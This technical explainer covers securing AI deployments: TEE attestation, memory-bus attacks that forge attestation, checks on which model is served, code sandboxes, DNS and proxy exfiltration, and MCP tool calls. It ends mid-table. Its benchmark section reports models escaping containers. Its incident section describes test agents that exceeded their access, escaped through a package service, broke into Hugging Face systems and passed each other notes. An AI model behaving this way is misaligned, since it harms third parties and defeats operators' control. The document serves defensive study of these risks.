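The inference server's defences protect it from callers, but they do little against the machine's operator. An operator with administrator rights can read the machine's memory. Encrypting the disk and network traffic doesn't prevent this, because an ordinary processor needs the weights and prompts in readable form while it works on them. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep this data from the operator. The hardware sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the machine, and signs evidence of which software runs inside it. For AI services, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine that uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, together with a GPU in a confidential mode.

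### From power-on to the key

Suppose a company wants to run its model in someone else's data centre, and a hospital wants to send patients' notes to that model. Neither wants the data centre's operator to read the weights or the notes. The machine first goes through five steps.

1. Measured boot. Before each piece of software starts, the part already running computes its hash and adds it to a chain: *m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ), where *c*ᵢ is the new piece. Replacing any piece changes the final value. This doesn't stop bad software from starting, but it leaves a record that the operator cannot rewrite.
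2. Encrypted memory. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to its private memory, with a key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have.
3. Protected link. The GPU starts in its confidential mode and agrees on session keys with the virtual machine. It cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver puts encrypted copies of the data in a shared buffer.
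4. Attestation. The virtual machine creates a key pair. The hardware signs a report containing the final measurement, the new public key and a random number chosen by whoever asked for the report, which shows that the report is new. The GPU signs its own report. Both signatures lead back to keys that the manufacturers hold.
5. Key release. A key service compares the reports with a list of approved values and sends the key for the weights only if they match.

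The company encrypts its weights and sends the file to the data centre, where the operator can copy it but not read it. After starting, the virtual machine sends its reports to the key service. The service encrypts the key to the weights with the public key in the report, so only that virtual machine can decrypt that key. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and copies them to the GPU over the protected link.

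The hospital's software requests the same reports, checks them and encrypts a patient's note with the virtual machine's public key. The load balancer and the network carry only ciphertext. Inside the TEE, the inference server decrypts the note, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

The company and the hospital each need their own check. If the operator ran the key service, it could approve software that copies the weights to disk. NVIDIA therefore describes a separate key-release authority that by default does not administer the machines, but the design does not protect against a compromised administrator at that authority. The hospital's software has to check the reports before it sends anything. If it skips the check, the hospital has no assurance that the protection is on. Both also need to know which software the approved hash identifies. If the supplier publishes source code that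 always builds into the same image, outsiders can inspect the code, build it and compare the hashes.

Microsoft points out that an approved server can still load a poisoned model, so the verifier should also check where the weights and other files came from. It recommends treating key release as a lease that expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. An expired lease can keep a changed machine from getting the key again, but it cannot recover weights already copied.

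An attestation report proves that some genuine machine runs the approved software, but it doesn't by itself prove that the client is connected to that machine. One way to tie the report to the connection is to put a key in the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

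Large models need several GPUs, which leaves another gap. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a server with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, where host software divides the GPUs among customers and sets the routes for traffic between GPUs. The customer can check the GPUs' reports but cannot verify that software or its routing tables. A customer with a single GPU doesn't depend on either.

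### Apple, NVIDIA and Cohere

In NVIDIA's reference architecture, which is a design for others to build from, the hospital controls who may send requests, where the outputs go and what gets logged, but it never gets readable weights. It still has to trust the image the company supplies, because NVIDIA's threat model excludes malicious images. The threat model also excludes side channels and physical attacks.

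Cohere runs its encrypted vault as a service. Its client software checks the attestation result from Intel's attestation service, then encrypts each request to a key generated inside the TEE. Each customer gets dedicated machines, so other customers cannot time a shared KV cache, though colleagues within one customer, such as a hospital, might still be able to.

Cohere's exclusions are similar to NVIDIA's but also include traffic patterns, which can reveal what a response says. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack on commercial assistants that sent each token in its own encrypted packet. The length of a packet revealed the length of its token, and a model trained on these lengths reconstructed 29% of the responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Confidential computing doesn't prevent this, because the packets have already left the TEE. A service can hide the token lengths by padding its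 packets or sending several tokens at once.

According to Zhou and colleagues, Apple's Private Cloud Compute combines hardware attestation, stateless processing and published software images. Stateless processing means the server keeps nothing from a request after answering it, which addresses the application logging that NVIDIA leaves to the customer's policy. Publishing the images lets outsiders look for code that keeps request data. Like the other two designs, Private Cloud Compute does not protect users if someone can forge the attestation.

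### The cost in speed

Zhou and colleagues cite an overhead of under 7% for most queries on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Two studies from 2026 measured the newer Blackwell generation. Asad and Grunseid (2026) used B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and Yin and Wang mainly used B300s. Some of the models were mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token.

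| GPU | Workload | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Most queries | Under 7% |
| B200 | Mixture of experts on four GPUs, tuned | 1.5% |
| B200 | The same model on eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| B200 | Small model on standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| B300 | Large model at a low, fixed request rate | 1.1% |
| B300 | Two ordinary models under full load | 13–14% |
| B300 | Two mixtures of experts under full load | 25–28% |

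Both studies found that the GPU's own arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Yin and Wang explain that the GPU's memory is protected by a firewall rather than by encryption, although Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted there too. The slowdown comes from moving data into and out of the GPU, and it is more noticeable on faster GPUs. In one test, the same software lost about 10% of its performance on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on a B300.

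The two studies attribute the slowdown to different causes. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. vLLM issued about 185 commands per step in their test, which would add about 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured increase from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. They therefore recommend recording a whole step in advance so that the GPU can replay it from one command. Yin and Wang tried this on a different model, and performance got slightly worse. They traced almost all of their loss to small copies into newly reserved memory, which took 44 times longer than usual. Turning off vLLM's asynchronous scheduling, which tries to overlap such copies with other work, reduced the loss from 21% to 9%.

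An operator should therefore measure its own workload before choosing a fix. Most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, and both pairs of authors work for companies with an interest in confidential computing. Loading is also slow by default. A 59 GiB model took 287 seconds to load onto a B300, but a loader that Yin and Wang designed for confidential mode cut this to 8.4 seconds.

### Attacks on the memory bus

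The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, which are separate parts on the motherboard. Server processors do this in a deterministic way. If *P* is the data, *a* its address and *K* the key, the stored value is

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*).

Writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext *C*, so an attacker who can watch the memory traffic can recognise repeated values without knowing the key. Nothing in *C* shows when the processor wrote it, so an old value also decrypts as well as a new one.

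Researchers have exploited these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Year | What the interposer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | Watches older DDR4 memory | Exposes secrets protected by Intel SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Redirects DDR4 addresses | Reads and changes memory protected by SGX |
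| TEE.fail | 2025 | Watches DDR5 memory | Extracts Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| DDRop | 2026 | Discards writes to DDR5 memory | Takes control of Intel confidential virtual machines and forges attestation, with more limited effects on AMD |

SGX, Intel's older technology, protects parts of programs instead of whole virtual machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup. They also needed control of the host's software, which a hostile operator already has. Using an Intel attestation key from a machine in fully trusted status, they signed reports for machines with no protection. They could also present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end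 for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE.

The DDRop attack is cheaper still. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, its board costs under $200, and the attacker needs software control of the server and brief physical access. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker can install the board in minutes and that it runs at the memory's normal speed, which makes it harder to notice than earlier devices.

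Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption on current processors by updating their microcode, the processor's updatable instructions. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because the ciphertext changed with every write, but it protected at most 512 MB of memory, while the server version protects up to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic at present.

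### If the operator is the attacker

The chip makers replied that their products are not meant to protect against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) stands by the company's earlier statement, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop. They treat software attacks differently. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (2026) describes a flaw that gave a hostile host full access to AMD confidential virtual machines without anyone touching the server, and AMD issued firmware updates for it.

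The reply is consistent with what the vendors had promised, and it is good enough against a hacked hypervisor or a remote administrator, since neither can fit a board to a memory socket. It is not good enough against a hostile data-centre operator, who owns the building and so has physical access. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that the Battering RAM researchers considered attackers between these extremes, including rogue cloud employees, technicians, police and people who tamper with memory modules during shipping. A technician could install a DDRop board during routine maintenance, whereas Cohere's examples of deep physical access, power analysis and invasive chip probing, sound like laboratory work.

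A stolen attestation key also creates risks beyond the machine it came from. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and sign reports that look genuine to anyone who accepts that type of processor. The attacker still has to get the hospital or the company's key service to connect to a machine they control, but checking the signature alone would not reveal the fraud.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from listed processors in places known to be secure. Intel says that customers should understand how the platforms they rely on are physically protected, and that a platform's owner can use machines' certificates to show which ones it controls. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsement by an organisation. These measures would exclude an attacker with a server at home, but the customer would have to trust whoever guards the listed machines. That may be acceptable if a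 service such as Cohere rents the machines from a large cloud company, because Cohere's staff would need an accomplice there. These measures don't help a customer who suspects the cloud company itself.

The company has more to lose than the hospital. A forged report exposes the notes that the hospital sends during the attack, but one mistaken key release gives away the whole model. The risk is greatest if the company sends its weights to a machine in a customer's building. The company could ask for guarded premises and regular inspections, or keep its most valuable models out of customers' buildings.

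Cryptography can protect a prompt without trusted hardware, but it is still far too slow for general use. In multi-party computation, several servers share a calculation so that none of them sees the input. Zhou and colleagues cite PUMA, which took about five minutes per token to run a 7-billion-parameter model this way. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. The method also assumes that the servers follow the protocol.

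### Checking which model answered

The operator can also run a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. A mid-2024 audit found differences at 11 of 31 endpoints, but it covered only four Llama models and doesn't show how common the problem is now. A customer has four main ways to check which model is running.

| Method | Needs the provider's help | Cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Yes | 1–3% of speed if well tuned, often more by default | Nobody has broken the hardware or stolen its keys |
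| Activation fingerprints (TOPLOC) | Yes | The verifier reruns each reply it checks | The verifier has the reference weights |
| Zero-knowledge proofs (zkLLM) | Yes | Up to 15 minutes per proof | The provider committed to the right weights |
| Statistical comparison | No | Many queries, plus runs of the reference model | The provider treats test queries like any others |

Attestation identifies the model only if the measured software checks the hash of the weights. The customer's connection also has to end inside the TEE. Otherwise a reseller could show a genuine attestation report but return answers from another model.

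With TOPLOC, the provider sends each reply with a short fingerprint of the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while processing text. The verifier runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. This is faster than generating the reply because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. The fingerprint tolerates tiny rounding differences between GPUs, which would completely change an ordinary hash, but still reveals a change of model, prompt or numerical precision.

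A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights, and then proves each answer against it. zkLLM has done this for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Each proof takes 15 minutes, so the method suits occasional audits better than ordinary traffic.

Statistical comparison is the method behind the 2024 audit, and a customer can use it alone. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of replies could come from the same distribution. If *x* and *x*′ are replies from the service, *y* and *y*′ are replies from the copy, and *k* measures how similar two texts are, the test estimates

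MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

The result is zero if the distributions are the same. It rises when replies from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other source. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so in a typical case it would miss a real difference almost a quarter of the time.

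A provider can make detection much harder by swapping the model for only some requests, a case that *API-TAIL* (2026) examines. If a fraction *ρ* of replies comes from the substitute *M*′, the service's distribution is (1 − *ρ*)*M\** + *ρM*′. This differs from *M\** by *ρ*(*M*′ − *M\**), so MMD² is *ρ*² times its value under a full swap. The customer then needs roughly 1/*ρ*² times as many samples, or about 100 times as many if the provider swaps one reply in ten.

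Honest providers can also fail the test. *API-TAIL* notes that providers choose their own temperature, default system prompt and other settings, often without documenting them. *CertClaim* (2026) makes the same objection to tests that compare a service with a single reference configuration. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the provider for its settings before accusing it of fraud.

Customers of closed models have no reference weights to check a service against. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes that a reseller's customers use the original provider's service as the reference instead. This works only if they trust that provider. Customers who buy directly from the provider can only compare the service's current replies with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change but not whether the service originally ran the promised model.

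Statistical comparison also cannot check whether a customer was billed for the right number of tokens. Zhou and colleagues describe CoIn, a system that lets a customer check the number of hidden reasoning tokens against a tree of hashes. It detects false counts or invented reasoning up to 94.7% of the time, but it needs the provider's help and doesn't show which model produced the tokens. An attested server could instead count the tokens itself and sign the total, if the counting code is part of the measured software.

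## Running code written by the model

A sandbox for generated code protects a machine from the program it runs, whereas confidential computing protects a customer's data from the machine's operator. An intruder normally has to find a flaw before running code on somebody else's computer. But when a model writes a Python program to add up a table, the application runs it immediately, so a web page that can steer the model may already have its code inside the sandbox. The sandbox then has to stop the program from taking over the machine and from misusing any service it is allowed to contact.

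### Four ways to confine a program

A program can do arithmetic by itself, but it needs the operating system's kernel to open a file, send data or start another program. A request to the kernel is called a system call, and Linux has more than 300 kinds. A mistake in the kernel's code for any of them might let a hostile program take control of the kernel.

The lightest method is to have the operating system refuse some of the program's system calls. On Linux, a process can use a filter called seccomp to permanently give up calls it doesn't need. The strictest mode allows only four calls, which is too few for Python to open its own library files, so most operators write a longer list of allowed calls. Programs break if the list leaves out calls they need, but the filter protects little if the list is too long. Two other Linux mechanisms, AppArmor and SELinux, restrict which files and operations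 a program can use. In May 2026 Docker described using all three as a stopgap to protect containers on unpatched machines from a kernel flaw called Copy Fail.

Containers give a program a separate view of files and network, and they usually filter its system calls too. Every call that the filter permits still goes to the host's own kernel, and Docker's default filter blocks few calls because it has to suit almost any program.

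gVisor, developed at Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This intermediate kernel is an ordinary process that receives the program's system calls and handles most of them itself. It runs behind a strict filter of its own, so it can make only a small set of calls to the host. A program that takes over gVisor's kernel would still need a mistake in the part of the host kernel behind those few calls.

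Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud, starts a small virtual machine, or microVM, with its own complete Linux kernel. The program can make any system call to that guest kernel, but the kernel can use only a few simple emulated devices, such as a disk and a network card.

The table below compares the four methods. The system call counts come from the Linux manual, Docker's and gVisor's documentation, and Agache, Brooker and colleagues' 2020 paper on Firecracker, which also gives the device list and the overheads. Young, Zhu and colleagues measured gVisor's speed in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019).

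| Method | What the code can call | What must be correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest seccomp filter | 4 system calls | The filter and the host kernel's code for those calls | Almost no time, but few programs run unchanged |
| Docker container with default settings | All but about 44 of the host kernel's 300 or more calls | Most of the host kernel, the container software and its configuration | Little or no slowdown |
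| gVisor | About 270 of 350 calls, handled by gVisor, which itself uses 50 to 70 host calls | gVisor's kernel, with part of the host kernel as a second barrier | Simple calls 2.2 times slower, opening some files 216 times slower |
| Firecracker | Any call to its own kernel, which sees a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller | The processor, the host kernel's virtualisation code and Firecracker, which is limited to 24 kinds of host call | About 125 milliseconds to start, under 5 MB of extra memory, slower disk access |

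gVisor's developers have since changed how it opens files, so an operator should measure its speed again before ruling it out. Firecracker's start-up time hardly matters to the summarising assistant, because the model usually takes longer than that to write the program. The extra memory matters more to a service that keeps thousands of sandboxes open, since each guest also needs memory for its own kernel.

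Docker, the company that made containers popular, now runs coding agents in microVMs. Its president, Mark Cavage, argues in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* that containers suit software that doesn't change after it is built, whereas an agent immediately installs packages and edits files. Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) reports Docker's claim that its cloud version starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Docker is selling the product, but the figure is plausible given Firecracker's startup time.

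A microVM still shares processor cores with the host, whereas Guillotine would use separate cores. The microVM's boundary is narrow enough to make formal proof more realistic than for a whole Linux kernel. But the hypervisor protects only what is kept out of the sandbox. One Docker mode lets the sandbox write to the developer's working folder. A hostile program can then alter the project's code, which the developer may later run outside the sandbox. The safer modes give the agent a private copy of the folder or no folder.

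### Testing whether models can escape

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models break out of containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness that the researchers added on purpose. Eight concern the software that starts containers, along with its settings, six concern the Linux kernel, and four concern Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. An expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others checked the ratings.

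The experiment needs a second sandbox, because a successful model would otherwise be loose on the researchers' own machine. Each attempt runs as follows.

1. The researchers start a virtual machine with no known weaknesses and put a file containing a secret string in it.
2. They start a container inside the virtual machine and give the model a command line there, usually with administrator rights inside the container.
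3. They tell the model that it is in a container and should get out, but not which weakness is present.
4. The model succeeds only if it submits the exact string, which it should be able to read only by leaving the container. It would then still be inside the virtual machine.

In the first round, each model had five attempts at each scenario and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, though many attempts cost only about a dollar. The large models usually succeeded at scenarios of difficulty 1 and 2, which would take a security professional less than half an hour. These mostly involve configuration mistakes, such as a container with excessive privileges or one that can control the Docker service on its host. At difficulty 3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model succeeded at difficulty 4 or 5, which involve harder flaws in the kernel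 or container software.

Reluctance, as well as low ability, can lower a model's score. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that newer training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its tokens in 92% of its failures, and nearly half of its attempts included language that resembled a refusal. An operator cannot count on this reluctance if a hostile page is steering the model.

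These results were out of date within two months. The researchers tested four newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 times, each time after crashing its own sandbox, so it succeeded in about 84% of attempts if all 90 ran. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed about 30 times. The improvement is real, since nobody had solved the hardest scenarios before, but the paper's comparison of 100% for Mythos Preview with 56% for Opus 4.5 exaggerates it. The first figure counts scenarios solved at least once, the second counts single attempts, and the newer models had 40 times as many tokens.

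The benchmark does not show how often models would escape from a well-maintained container, because every scenario contained a known flaw and nobody was watching for an attack. The benchmark also excludes escapes from the hypervisor, attacks through shared hardware and previously unknown flaws, so it provides no evidence about Firecracker. A score of 100% on the public scenarios leaves no room to measure stronger models. AISI keeps a private set of scenarios for its own evaluations.

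The models found four routes that the researchers had not planned. Two used default login details left in the virtual machine layer, so a second layer of isolation needs to be configured as carefully as the first. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises using at least a hypervisor, with a restricted container inside it. That advice fits the results. Patching and careful settings would have closed all 18 scenarios, but an operator who relies on containers alone has to get every setting right on every machine.

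### What an allowlist passes on

Many sandboxed programs need some network access. A coding agent, for example, may have to install packages or call its model provider. The usual compromise is to block outbound connections except to a short allowlist of approved services. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists network isolation as a separate layer from the hypervisor, because a virtual machine with an open connection can send out anything it can read.

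The allowlist controls only the first connection. Let *D*(*x*) be the set of services that *x* can contact directly. If the program can get each service to make requests on its behalf, its real reach from sandbox *s* is

*R*(*s*) = *D*(*s*) ∪ ⋃ *R*(*a*), taken over every *a* in *D*(*s*).

Suppose the sandbox's allowlist contains only a package mirror, and the mirror can connect to the whole internet to download packages. In the worst case, the program in the sandbox can reach the whole internet through the mirror. It can reach much less if the mirror fetches only genuine packages from approved sources. The mirror is therefore part of the trusted computing base that keeps the program from contacting unapproved hosts. A flaw that lets callers choose what the mirror fetches, such as server-side request forgery, would remove that protection even if the sandbox itself were intact.

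A service without flaws can also extend a program's reach. Two sandboxes that can write to the same mirror can exchange messages through it. If the allowlist includes a public code-hosting site, a program can upload data to an attacker's account there, provided the attacker supplies the login. A rule based on the site's name would allow this, because the attacker's account is at the same address as legitimate accounts.

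An operator can avoid most of these problems by copying the needed packages into the sandbox image before the program starts. The table-adding program needs only Python and perhaps one or two libraries, so it can run without a mirror. When an agent has to choose packages as it works, the mirror can serve a fixed, read-only collection from a machine with no outbound connection. A separate program, which no sandbox can contact, can add new packages to the collection. With this setup, the agent has to wait when it needs a package that nobody has added.

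### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the containers had no direct internet access. But they could install software through an internal package service called Artifactory, which had wider network access.

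From 8 July, the models used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face, found login details that other people had exposed, and used those and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

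The sandbox also failed on 9 July, when two of the models separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their containers. The second then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network rules still blocked it, but it got around them by going through Artifactory, a service the rules allowed.

One reading is that the containment was poor. Models had reached the internet through Artifactory by 26 May, and an internal team noticed forbidden internet access around then. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff decided it didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The models were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes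 this as a failure to act on several warnings. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that sandboxed agents did not need access to a caching proxy.

The other reading is that the models were unusually capable and persistent. They found flaws that neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's developer, JFrog, had known about. One Artifactory release lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026). Copies of the models working on separate tasks left one another notes in Artifactory about what they had learned. They went from running code in one Hugging Face container to administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The tests may have encouraged this behaviour, because 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.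 Those 198 make up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed in their notes.

Both readings are partly true, but the first explains more of the outcome. The models' capability explains how they got through Artifactory, but not why a service available to untrusted programs could reach the internet, or why it still could six weeks after models had first misused it. OpenAI also has some interest in the second reading, because it makes the failure look harder to prevent. Yet the company's response supports the first. Within days it had denied the test environment outbound access and moved every workload there into microVMs, and it later removed Artifactory from that environment. Still, the models' skill means operators should expect flaws in any service they allow, including unreported ones.

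Containing the models also does not require knowing their motives. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be mapping out what it could do. The break-in was just as serious for Hugging Face even if the agent's motive was harmless. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed misconfigured tests of their own models, so weak test environments are not limited to OpenAI.

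OpenAI's new design assumes that any single workload, service or machine could be compromised. High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine. One set of network rules applies at the sandbox and an independent set applies to the whole group of machines, and a compromised service should not be able to change either. This independence is important because in July both the sandbox and the route out depended on controls that the same models could attack. High-risk workloads must not have any route to the internet, direct or through another service, though some can read stored copies of web pages. Supporting services must be isolated, restricted or replaced.

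OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company ran that check after it knew what to look for. The alert on 27 June did reach the right people, so the pause rule may prove more useful than the extra alerts.

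### Name lookups in a sandbox without a network

The remaining cases do not require escaping the sandbox. Code can send data out through the Domain Name System (DNS), which programs use to find a site's numerical address from its name. A lookup may pass through several servers, and if none of them has stored the answer, it reaches a server that the name's owner controls. The owner then receives any data the code put in the name, which has room for only a small amount, such as a password.

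Amazon's code interpreter, which runs model-written code in the cloud, has a mode that is meant to have no network access. Programs in that mode could still look up domain names, which Amazon called intended behaviour. This may well be useful to some customers, but a developer who takes "no network" literally would leave private data in a sandbox that can leak it.

Docker treated a similar gap as a vulnerability. According to OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026), the product checked web traffic against an allowlist but forwarded every DNS lookup to the host unchecked. The virtual machine itself worked correctly. Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* also cites Dhruv Ahuja's account of OpenAI models getting past network restrictions that relied on DNS.

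An operator can close this gap by disabling name lookups in sandboxes that don't need a network. If a sandbox does need one, a proxy outside it can check each requested name against the allowlist and look up only approved names. The proxy should then connect to the address it found, and the network should block every other route out of the sandbox. Filtering names alone is weaker, because a program that already knows a site's IP address can connect without a lookup.

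For the summarising assistant, "a sandbox without network access" should mean that the program cannot send any network traffic, including DNS lookups. The application can pass the table in before the program starts and read the total after it finishes.

### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

An agent that calls a paid service needs an API key, and any key inside the sandbox is available to whatever runs there. Daytona, a company that rents out sandboxes, kept a customer's key in the memory of a process inside each one, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026). Daytona's standard sandbox image let any user become administrator without a password, so anyone with a command line in the sandbox could read the key and act as the customer. Daytona fixed the flaw on the day it received the report.

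A credential proxy avoids this by keeping the key on the host. In Docker's design, a request goes through these steps.

1. The developer stores the real key on the host and approves the services that may receive it.
2. The agent sends its request with a placeholder where the key would go.
3. The proxy on the host intercepts the request, checks which service it is for and replaces the placeholder with the real key.
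4. The proxy forwards the request to the service.

Docker says the sandbox sees only the placeholder while this arrangement is active. The key's safety then depends on the step 3 check, which was wrong from September to November 2026.

The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports the flaw, which Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs discovered. Developers can install a third-party kit, a package that configures an agent and names the services it uses. When a developer approved a kit's request for a key, Docker recorded the service and the domains that the developer had agreed to. Let *A* be that list of approved domains for a service and *K* the list in the current version of the kit. For a request to domain *d*, the proxy should have added the key only if

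*d* ∈ *A*.

The proxy actually added the key if *A* existed and *d* ∈ *K*. The two rules give the same result until the kit's supplier changes *K*. The supplier could then include its own server in *K* through an update, and the proxy would send the real key there without asking the developer again. The log recorded an allowed connection but contained no record of a key.

Anderson's reference monitor helps to locate the mistake in the proxy, which relied on a list that the attacker could edit. Docker had written down the right permissions, and the proxy handled every relevant request. The virtual machine could not protect the key, because the host itself sent it. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces Docker's description, which agrees with Kennedy's on this point.

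Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a dummy Anthropic key and a test server on his own machine. Thirteen built-in integrations used the same code, including those for OpenAI and GitHub, though he tested only one. The Hacker News knew of no attacks exploiting the flaw. Kennedy rates it 6.9 out of 10 and Docker rates it 5.6, both medium under the newest version of the standard severity scale. They disagree about whether to count harm to the account that the key opens, which is most of the damage when a developer's GitHub key can change the company's code.

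Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. PCQuest says the new version enforces the approved destinations, and recommends replacing any keys that may have leaked. Developers can limit the damage from a similar mistake by giving each sandbox its own key with few permissions, since Docker's stored keys apply to every sandbox on the machine by default. They can also pin a kit to an exact version and review changes before accepting them.

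Even a correct proxy protects only the key. A hostile program in the sandbox can still send requests to the approved service, and the proxy will attach the real key to each of them. If the key permits deleting a repository, the program can delete it without reading the key.

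## Calling tools: arguments, credentials and authority

A tool server, like a credential proxy, often has far more authority than the web page or user that prompted the call. MCP divides the work of checking calls among several programs. Its current rules are in the version dated 28 July 2026, which was still the latest in September according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026).

### The path of a tool call

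In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is the application that the user sees. It creates a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. The protocol makes the host responsible for consent and security policy. The host also keeps the full conversation, so that servers receive only what they need.

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to delete an old draft from her team's folder, and a file server offers a tool called delete_file. The call goes through seven steps, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets duties for most of them.

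1. Discovery. The client sends a tools/list request. The server must return the tools available to this caller, each with a name, usually a description, and an input schema that specifies the form of the arguments.
2. Description. The host puts these definitions into the context so that the model can read them. They may include annotations, such as a claim that the tool only reads data. The client must distrust annotations unless it trusts the server.
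3. Proposal. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, in this case delete_file and old.txt. The client should show Ana the arguments and ask her to confirm a sensitive operation.
4. Validation. The client sends the proposal in a tools/call request, and the server must validate every argument.
5. Authorisation. The server must apply access controls and limit how often callers can use the tool.
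6. Execution. The server deletes the file. The client should stop waiting after a set time, although the deletion may still go ahead.
7. Result. The server must sanitise its output and follow the output schema if it published one. The client should validate the result before the model reads it, and log the call. A valid result can still contain instructions aimed at the model.

The server's duties are mandatory, while most of the client's are only recommended. This works well when an honest server faces a hostile caller. But a hostile server can ignore its duties, leaving the user to depend on confirmation prompts and other checks that a client may omit.

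Authorisation is also optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that if a server reached over HTTP supports authorisation, it should follow the rules of OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access to an account. A server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its environment instead. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the security company Akamai, says however that the new version of the protocol mandates OAuth 2.1.

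### Three checks before a deletion

Suppose a server offers a tool called delete_file, which may delete files only inside /team/drafts. Its schema requires one text field, path, and forbids any others. Ana can edit that folder, but her colleague Ben can only read it. Before deleting a file, the server must check that the arguments fit the schema, that the path is inside /team/drafts, and that the caller currently has permission to delete the file.

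| Caller | Path | Fits the schema | Value allowed | Caller allowed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 42 (a number) | No | Not reached | Not reached |
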